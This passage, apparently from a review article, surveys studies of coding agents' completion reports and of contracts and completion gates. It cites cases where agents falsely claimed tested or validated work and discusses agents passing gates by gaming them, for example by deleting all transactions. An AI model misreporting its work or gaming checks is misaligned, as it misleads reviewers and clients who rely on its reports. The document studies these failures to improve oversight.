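where precision is the share of the detector's verdicts for that class that are right, and recall is the share of claims in that class that it finds. FaithDetector's F1 is 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones. Macro-F1 is their average, 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple request.

A detector this accurate could greatly reduce the number of claims a reviewer has to check. A reviewer who read only the flagged claims would read 463 of the 2,356, about a fifth. Of the unread claims, 63 (3.3%) would be unfaithful. In one report, the agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls down. FaithDetector detected that the code used a "Load more" button instead, which the simple request missed.

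Some false alarms come from requiring too much evidence. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file that the command normally creates. The file hadn't existed before, and the command succeeded. FaithDetector still flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

The more serious limitation is that neither the detector nor the researchers ran the software. They judged whether the log supported each claim, so a claim can count as faithful even when the software doesn't work. If the time tracker's agent had reported that the restart test passed on `e3d8`, that claim would have matched the log, even though the tracker still lost its last entry.

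### Work that nobody checked

Khan and Kumar K S instead looked at whether the agent had run any check that could support a claim that the work was finished. Their sessions contained 893 episodes in which an agent edited code, each running from one developer message to the next. They counted an episode as unverified if the agent ran no check after its last edit. Checks included tests, builds, running the changed program and opening the page in a browser.

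A set of rules labelled 25.1% of the episodes as unverified. To measure the rules' errors, Khan inspected random samples of 30 episodes with each label. The "unverified" label was right in 25 of 30 cases, and the "verified" label in 29 of 30. The corrected estimate is

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234,

or 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. The interval is wide because the correction depends on so few inspected episodes.

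The agents also kept to-do lists. Of 322 items that an agent marked as completed after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the completion mark. This figure probably overstates the problem, because an agent that finishes three items and then tests them together would count as having completed all three without a check. Khan and Kumar K S didn't correct this figure for errors in their rules.

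In another respect, both figures overstate the share of episodes that were verified. The logs record that a check ran but not whether it passed, so an episode that ended with a failing test counts as verified.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the rules put the unverified share at 42.1%, mainly because it missed builds and short scripts that the agents used to test their work. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks that the final version recognised.

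The 45 sessions show that the second side can't assume an agent tested the final version just because it was there for the whole run. They don't show that the agents lied, since an agent that skipped a check may have admitted it. All the sessions come from one developer's computer at Intel and one product, GitHub's Copilot in the editor VS Code, so they can't show how often agents skip checks elsewhere. They also leave out anything the developer tested by hand.

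### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

Wang and colleagues audited 61 final reports from AgentSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other AI agents. They compared each report with the run's log, its files and the feedback the coding agent had received. Of the 40 reports that claimed completion, nine (22.5%) conflicted with those records. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure did.

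In most of the contradicted reports on newly built agents, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its code-repair program produced the required output on both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In a different kind of failure, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with every citation leading to a source. One round earlier, the evaluator had given the agent 5 points out of 100 on both example cases and found no matching citations.

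Nine is the minimum number of false claims of completion, because failing AgentSWE's hidden cases didn't count as a contradiction. Only three of the 50 agents built from scratch scored above 50 out of 100 on those cases, so at least 20 of the 23 reports that called one of them complete described an agent that scored 50 or less. The records contradicted only six of those 23 reports. This is the strongest evidence against trusting a report just because its writer saw the whole run. The coding agents that wrote these reports had done so, but the run didn't include the cases that their software would fail.

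The result for admissions is more encouraging, because none of the 21 was contradicted. If the nine contradictions had been spread at random over the 61 reports, the chance of this would have been only about 1.6%, so the difference between the two groups is probably real. But 21 reports is a small sample. Even if the true error rate for admissions were 13%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 21.

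An admission is also easier to get right than a claim of success. "I didn't finish the export" is true if any part of the export is missing, while "the export works" is true only if all of it works. But an accurate admission about one feature doesn't show that the agent listed every gap.

In the tasks that extended existing products, Wang and colleagues audited the delivered agents instead of the coding agents. In 13 of 33 runs, the delivered agent reported an outcome that its own records contradicted. A client who buys an AI agent may therefore have to check both the builder's reports and the product's.

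### When agents test and review their own work

An agent often reports that it tested or reviewed its work. The value of that claim as evidence depends on what the tests covered, and an agent's tests can repeat its misreading of the task, as MiniMax-M2.5's tests did with the dates in log lines.

Wang and colleagues asked coding agents to test their software more by inventing at least six varied cases, running the software on each and logging the results. The average score on the hidden cases rose from 39.2 to 48.9 for software that translates scientific PDFs, but only from 29.6 to 31.2 for software that makes presentations. Each condition had three builds, and the gain on PDFs was within the normal variation between builds.

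In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), Patel, Liao and colleagues studied defects that the task description doesn't mention. They collected 212 pairs of changes to open-source projects, where the second change fixed a defect that the first had introduced. They gave the agent only the first task, then ran the tests for both that task and the later defect.

In one task, a library had to run some steps in a different order. The new order made the library read a certain kind of Python object twice, and the second reading returned nothing. The repair takes one line, but all eleven models missed the problem.

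On average, the models solved the stated task in 60.7% of cases, but they both solved it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. Lack of skill wasn't the main reason, since five of the models repaired the defect 91.2% of the time when Patel and colleagues described it to them.

For three models, Patel and colleagues added a self-review. After finishing, the same agent inspected its own change and repaired anything it found.

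| Model | Stated task solved, without → with self-review | Task solved and later defect avoided, without → with self-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% → 69.8% | 18.4% → 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% → 68.4% | 24.5% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% → 57.1% | 17.0% → 18.4% |

Self-review helped all three models avoid more of the later defects, but it also broke work that had been correct. With self-review, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 31 fewer of the 212 stated tasks. So when an agent reports that it reviewed its work and fixed problems, a reviewer has reason to rerun the earlier tests.

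The paper's full title answers its own question with "They Don't", which is harsher than the data justify. Human programmers and reviewers had missed all of these defects, and half of the fixes took at least 88 days. Patel and colleagues chose the tasks for that reason, so the results can't show whether agents are worse than people at foreseeing problems. But they do show that when an agent says it looked for problems and found none, its report is weak evidence that there are none.

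### Which parts of a report a reviewer can use

Whether an agent's report is useful as evidence probably depends on which part is used and for what. A reviewer can act on an admitted gap without confirming it. If the agent writes that it never tried the installer, the reviewer can mark the installation item as unknown. If that admission is false, the only result is an unnecessary check, whereas believing a false claim of success can lead the reviewer to accept broken software.

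However, if admissions are rewarded, an agent could avoid every false claim by expressing doubt about everything, which would make its report useless. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* proposes a test for this, in which evaluators score an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report of the same work, and the accurate one should score highest.

A pointer to a log is useful if the reviewer opens the log. One agent in the unfaithful-report study ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and bad formatting, and filtered the output down to little more than a single line. That line gave the number of files checked and showed that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but the same line can also appear when Biome has found errors, and a later check found one.

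The log should come from the harness, because an agent can write anything in its own summary. It should record what happened as well as what the agent requested, since 40 of the 3,548 edits requested in Khan and Kumar K S's sessions never succeeded. Whoever shares a log should remove secrets first, because 16 of the 45 sessions contained text that looked like passwords or access keys.

The commands are the most valuable part of an agent's report, because someone else can rerun them on the delivered revision. The new result is then the evidence, and the report only supplies the instructions. The reviewer still has to read what each command checks, because the tracker's faulty restart test would have passed again if rerun.

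Suppose the agent had sent Ines a short report with revision `b71e` of the tracker. She could use it like this:

| Line in the report | What Ines does with it |
|---|---|
| "I haven't tried the installer on another computer." | She marks R6 as unknown and tries the installer first. |
| "The restart test passed. See the test log." | She opens the log and finds that the test ran on `9c04`, so R5 is unknown. |
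| "To repeat the export test, run this command." | She runs it on `b71e` and keeps the new result as evidence for R4. |
| "The tracker is complete." | She ignores it, because the ten items decide that. |

According to the unfaithful-report study, how thoroughly to check a report should depend on the decision it informs. A wrong count of to-dos may do little harm. In another case, an agent reported that a fix was already part of a proposed change, but the project had merged that change more than an hour before the fix existed. Anyone who relied on that report would have believed that the project contained the fix.

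The same study recommends that an agent claiming success state the version, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. For the OpenCode plugin, the agent would report that the plugin loaded in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in, and that nobody had yet tried it in OpenCode. The researchers haven't tested whether people make better decisions with reports like this.

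### What would settle the disagreement

None of these studies measures how often reports are wrong about the software itself. Two compare reports with logs, and Soei records only whether a check took place. Measuring the error rate would require independent re-execution, in which someone else runs the delivered revision to test each claim.

A study of this kind would split each report into separate claims, such as "the test passed", "the feature works" and "I didn't do this". People who hadn't seen the agent's log would then test each claim. The study would need separate results for each model and type of task, because a model that reports accurately on small bug fixes may not do so on whole applications.

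The study should also record how long each check takes. If a claim is wrong with probability p, acting on a wrong claim costs L, and a check that reliably catches the error costs c, then checking pays when

p × L > c.

For example, if a false claim causes an hour of rework and a check takes two minutes, checking saves time when more than one claim in 30 is wrong. The first side would be right about kinds of claim that are wrong more often than that, and the second side about kinds that are wrong less often.

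Old logs aren't enough for this. In the study of unfaithful reports, the original working environments couldn't be restored from the transcripts, so a new study would have to save the delivered revision and its environment when the agent hands over the work.

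## Do contracts and completion gates repay their cost?

Writing a contract takes someone's time, and producing the evidence takes the agent's time. A completion gate, a check that the agent must pass before it may end the task, adds more work and can also delay good work. In return, supporters expect up to three benefits: more correct software, easier review and earlier discovery of gaps. A study can show one of these benefits without testing the other two.

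### A contract for easy tasks

Schmalbach ran a pilot in June 2026 that compared a contract with a good prompt. The ten tasks all concerned his web service of about 600 lines, with two tasks of each kind: fixing failing tests, repairing input checks, adding missing tests, tidying code and correcting documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 did the work under three conditions:

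- *Prompt.* The agent got a bug report or request of the kind a competent colleague would write.
- *Contract.* The agent got the same information, set out as a contract that also listed the evidence to return.
- *Contract with a template.* The agent also had to fill in a report with fixed sections, including remaining risks and a checklist for the reviewer.

Sixty of the 64 runs formed 30 pairs, each with one prompt run and one contract run by the same model on the same task. The other four were trials of the template.

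Each result then went through hidden checks. For the two tasks about missing tests, these were mutation checks on the agent's new tests. All 64 runs passed, and no agent changed a file outside its allowed scope. Because the agents with ordinary prompts also passed every check, the pilot couldn't show whether contracts make software more correct.

It could show a difference in the reports. Three reviewers, all of them copies of Sonnet 4.6, scored every delivery without being told which condition it came from. The table compares the 30 pairs. (Tokens are the units of text that a model processes and its provider bills for.)

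| Measure | Prompt | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of the evidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Ambiguity, from 1 to 5 (lower is better) | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Reports that list changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Reports that state known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Average length of the report, in characters | 769 | 1,661 |
| Tokens per run | 20,087 | 22,690 (+13%) |
| Time per run | 32.7 seconds | 45.2 seconds (+38%) |

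The evidence score rose in 22 of the 30 pairs and fell in none. The reviewers' decisions to accept or reject hardly changed, which makes sense because all the work was correct.

The contract adds only 12.5 seconds and about 2,600 tokens per run. The pilot can't show how this overhead would grow on larger tasks. Writing a summary might take about as long for a big change as for a small one, but the agents also wrote more tests under the contract, and that work would probably grow with the number of requirements. The figures also leave out the time someone spends writing the contract, which could easily be the largest part of the overhead for a one-line bug fix.

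Haiku, the weaker model, gained more than Sonnet. Its evidence scores rose by 1.00, compared with 0.75 for Sonnet, and its ambiguity scores fell by 0.50, compared with 0.10. Schmalbach attributes the difference to Sonnet already writing better reports unprompted. If so, this benefit may shrink as models improve, although only ten of the pairs came from Haiku.

The evidence score is also a weak measure of whether review gets easier. The contract required agents to list limitations and tests, and the reviewers gave them credit for doing so. That doesn't show that a person would reach a verdict faster or be right more often. Schmalbach didn't measure review time, and a person would have more than twice as much report to read under the contract, or three and a half times as much with the template.

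The reviewers also came from the same model family as the agents, and another Claude model ran the experiment and drafted the paper, so they may all be biased toward the same style of report. Schmalbach recommends repeating some of the reviews with human reviewers.

### A contract for tasks that agents fail

*Spec2Vision* (Jabour and Ivanov, August 2026) reports the opposite problem, software that starts but is mostly wrong. In the study, a fairly small open model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote computer-vision software for 17 tasks, such as tracking objects or estimating depth. Each task specified the layout of the input data, the outputs and the accuracy measures to report.

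Some runs used a single agent, which got a brief description of the task, a contract or the full original specification. Others used a staged process:

1. An architect agent turns the specification into a plan and a contract that lists the files and interfaces to produce.
2. A generator agent writes the software.
3. A fixed program, the preflight check, looks for faults such as syntax errors, broken imports and undeclared dependencies, and tries a short run.
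4. If it finds a serious structural fault, the generator gets up to two chances to repair it.
5. A tester agent checks the result against the task.

Each condition had 85 runs, five per task. The last two rows of the table show the staged process with one part removed.

| Condition | Runs that produced working packages | Runs that passed the task's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, brief description | 85 | 17 |
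| Single agent, contract | 85 | 27 |
| Single agent, full specification | 85 | 35 |
| Staged process | 82 | 81 |
| Staged process without structural repair | 55 | 55 |
| Staged process without the preflight check | 82 | 39 |

("Working" means only that the package imported and completed a trial run.)

A contract alone gave a small gain over a brief description, from 17 to 27. The gain probably comes from the extra information in the contract, because the brief description left out some of what the tests required. Agents with the full specification did at least as well as those with the contract, so these results don't suggest that rewriting a good specification as a contract helps a single agent.

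The lane-detection task shows that a package can run without delivering what the client needs. The contract required each road lane as a series of connected line segments, along with accuracy figures for lanes. The single agent with the brief description produced a package that ran in all five attempts, but its outputs or measures were generic. It had never seen the contract, so it lacked the requirements rather than ignored them. The staged process passed all five times.

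The clearest evidence for gates comes from removing the preflight check. The packages still ran about as often, but the number that passed the tests fell from 81 to 39. Jabour and Ivanov attribute 39 of the 46 failures to placeholders or mock components, which stand in for unwritten code. With the check in place, faults could be reported to the generator in time to fix them. Installation checks should run early for the same reason. The preflight result is the closest either study comes to showing that gates reveal faults earlier, but neither recorded when anyone first noticed a fault.

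The comparison favours the staged process because the tests check whether the software satisfies the contract that the process was built around, not how well it detects lanes. Jabour and Ivanov also didn't record how many hours of computing each condition used, so the study can't show how much computing the improvement required.

### How gate errors add up

Whether a gate is worth having depends on its two error rates and on how many deliveries are complete to begin with. Suppose that 60 of 100 deliveries are complete, and that a gate has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%. Then:

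- Of the 60 complete deliveries, 57 pass and 3 go back.
- Of the 40 incomplete deliveries, 4 pass and 36 go back.

The client receives 61 deliveries, of which 57, or about 93%, are complete. Without the gate, 60% would be. In general, if q is the share of deliveries that are complete, α the false acceptance rate and β the false rejection rate, then

share of accepted deliveries that are complete = q(1 − β) ÷ [q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α].

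The same gate gives very different results with better or worse agents:

| Complete before the gate, out of 100 | Complete, accepted | Incomplete, accepted | Complete, sent back | Share of accepted work that is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 60 | 57 | 4 | 3 | 93% |
| 100 | 95 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

The last row describes Schmalbach's tasks, where every delivery is already complete, so a gate can only do harm. The first row shows that even a fairly accurate gate can't make up for an agent that usually fails.

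The client can then compare costs. Let L be the extra cost of finding a gap after acceptance instead of at the gate, R the cost of sending back a complete delivery, and c the cost of running the gate once. The average saving per delivery is

(1 − q)(1 − α)L − qβR − c.

Suppose L is 60 minutes, R is 20 and c is 5. In the example with 60 complete deliveries, the gate saves 21.6 − 0.6 − 5 = 16 minutes per delivery. If 98% of deliveries are complete and a late fault adds only 10 minutes, the same gate adds nearly 6 minutes per delivery.

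These figures assume that each delivery goes through the gate once. In practice, the agent changes the software after a rejection and submits it again, and a faulty delivery only has to get through once. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, give the chance of this over m attempts as

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ,

if the software stays faulty and the gate's errors on each attempt are independent. With a false acceptance rate of 10%, the chance is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. An agent that repairs the real fault does better than this. An agent that learns what satisfies the gate could do worse, and Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest measuring whether the error rate rises with each attempt. A gate's error rate therefore means little unless the number of permitted attempts comes with it.

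People often respond to false acceptance by adding a second gate. If a delivery must pass both gates, the second can't increase false acceptance, however bad it is, because the delivery must still pass the first. But it can increase false rejection, just as extra tests in a suite can.

### A gate that nothing passed

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example of this. Its system checks a coding agent's claim to have finished before accepting it. A separate program, the State Gateway, keeps the only official record of progress. It records a step as done only if the agent's report matches the current task, the assigned agent and the exact version of the files, and a reviewer has then examined that same version. If anything doesn't match, the work stops.

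Zhao and colleagues tested three setups on the same 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks. Each run had 30 minutes, including any time spent on review and the gate. They scored each final patch with hidden tests, whether or not the gate had accepted it.

| Setup | Correct patches |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 14 of 20 |
| Agent and reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| Agent, reviewer and full gate | 7 of 19 |

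(The researchers excluded two runs that had been exposed to an earlier solution or to private material.)

None of the 19 gated runs reached the final step, so the gate blocked all seven correct patches as well as the twelve incorrect ones. Blocking every patch prevents false acceptance, but it yields no more accepted work than not using the agent at all. The study gives no false acceptance rate for the gate.

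Most of the failures were administrative. In eight runs, the agent's report or its record of the changed files didn't have the form or fingerprint that the gate required. Six runs failed while setting up the task or confirming which agent was doing it. In three, the system couldn't confirm that an earlier message had arrived, and didn't resend it because that might have duplicated the work. The last two broke other rules.

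Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harness should fill in the fingerprints and identifiers, leaving the model to work on the code. This would keep the useful rule that evidence must belong to the delivered revision, without requiring the agent to copy long strings correctly. They haven't yet tested this version.

The results are only exploratory, because Zhao and colleagues planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing early results. The lower score with a reviewer alone conflicts with the gains from critics in the comparison of 17 checking designs, but with so few runs it could be due to chance. The full gate's result is harder to attribute to chance, because the agent with the gate solved no task that the agent alone had failed, and it failed six that the agent alone had solved. This shows that the gate they tested was unusable, but other strict gates might still be usable.

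Time limits can also block good work. Bhardwaj and colleagues maintain a collection of 69 automated tasks, each with its own gate. They found that 65 allowed a total of 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, while a typical turn by a real agent took 48 seconds. Nobody had noticed because the harness checked the limit only between attempts, and the simple demonstration program finished each attempt in under half a second. When they made the harness enforce the limits properly, they also had to lengthen the limits.

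### Measuring a gate, and keeping it working

The arithmetic above requires real error rates, which few people who use a gate know. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured theirs with mutation checks. They damaged finished work that a gate had accepted and counted how often the gate still accepted it. They also made harmless changes to see how often the gate rejected good work.

This revealed 47 faults in gates that had already passed review. One gate checked that a company's debits equalled its credits and that every transaction had a category. Empty accounts satisfy both conditions, so the easiest way to pass was to delete all the transactions. The agent's instructions forbade this, but the gate didn't check for it.

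After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work, but the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to guide the repairs. They therefore tested the unchanged gates on a new kind of damage, which kept the structure of each document or program but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 pieces, or 23.3%. Three gates passed legal or privacy documents that had every required heading and no text underneath. The researchers had already fixed the same fault in a different gate but hadn't checked these three for it.

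In the example where 60 of 100 deliveries are complete and the false rejection rate is still 5%, a false acceptance rate of zero would mean that all accepted work is complete. At 23.3%, about 14% of accepted work would be incomplete. Neither rate can be used to predict results with real agents, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than the planted ones.

False rejection may be harder for a gate's author to foresee. Bhardwaj and colleagues had earlier found six faults by hand, four that let bad work through and two that rejected good work. The gates' authors had documented three of the first four but neither of the other two. One of those two rejected a legitimate way of marking a major change in a commit message, the short note that accompanies a code change. Six cases are only weak evidence, but they are a reason to test gates on good work as well as bad.

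A gate that works today can also stop working as the code changes. Suppose a gate checks that every file in the folder `exports/` is valid. If someone later moves the exports to another folder, the gate will still pass because it has no files to check.

Bhardwaj and colleagues expect outdated gates to let bad work through more often than they reject good work, because people complain about rejections. They propose keeping a fixed set of damaged examples and running them through the gate at each new version of the project. If the gate catches fewer of them although its own code is the same, it has become less effective. They haven't run this experiment, so nobody knows how quickly this happens, but anyone who adds a gate should expect to keep maintaining it.

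### Which tasks justify the cost

A small, clear task probably doesn't need a full contract. In one of Schmalbach's tasks, agents properly corrected a renamed command in the setup instructions when given an ordinary request. Where a mistake would be obvious and easy to undo, a clear prompt and the project's existing tests should be enough. It is still worth asking the agent to list the files it changed, with reasons, and the tests it ran. Schmalbach recommends this as a default because agents nearly always comply when asked and rarely do it otherwise.

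Contracts look more worthwhile when the agent can't guess the requirements, or when the reviewer wasn't involved in the request. For the time tracker, Ines's answers added five requirements missing from her request, including that her hours must remain saved after a restart. Writing them down took a few minutes, and losing a month of billable hours would cost her far more.

Gates make sense where agents often fail and users would discover the failure late. The cheapest ones to start with are fixed programs that check the software's dependencies and try to run it, like the preflight check in *Spec2Vision*. Several coding tools already have a place to attach such a program. The coding agent OpenHands, for example, lets a project block completion until the tests pass, according to Koch's *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026). Gates that only report that the work is incomplete,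 without finding a specific fault, are harder to justify, since they raised costs by about half or more for modest gains in the 17-design comparison.

Koch also proposes demanding stronger evidence and more independent checking as the risk increases. That fits the arithmetic, because L varies more between tasks than the other quantities do. A fault in a throwaway prototype may waste a few minutes, while a fault in a payment system may cost thousands of customers their money. Koch doesn't claim to have shown that this approach works better in production.

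Even for risky work, an elaborate gate like LoopSkill's is justified only once it can accept a correct delivery. High risk makes false acceptance more harmful, but if a gate never accepts anything, people have to either abandon the work or bypass the gate.

### A trial that could settle it

A better trial would use tasks that agents complete about half the time, so that a contract or gate could raise that rate. It would need four groups: a prompt alone, a contract alone, a prompt with a gate, and a contract with a gate. The prompt and contract should contain the same information, as in Schmalbach's pilot, or the trial would partly measure the effect of giving the agent more information.

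Several people would review each delivery, because a single reviewer can miss a false claim. In Schmalbach's pilot, an agent claimed to have fixed four failing login tests when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers didn't flag it. The trial would record each reviewer's verdict and how many minutes it took. A separate, more thorough examination would establish whether the software was complete, and comparing the verdicts with its results would give the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

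The trial would also record when each gap was first detected, and whether the agent, the gate, a reviewer or a user detected it. No study described here measures this, although earlier discovery may be the largest of the three benefits. The trial would also have to count the time people spend writing contracts and maintaining gates.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 70% in the share of complete deliveries, at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 350 deliveries per group. Detecting an increase from 60% to 80% would require only about 80 per group. Giving every group the same tasks would reduce these numbers somewhat.

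Contracts may only produce fuller reports, in which case people will take just as long to review the work and make just as many mistakes. If they do help people find gaps sooner, the agent and the gate will catch more gaps before reviewers or users do, and the recorded times will show how much rework that saves.
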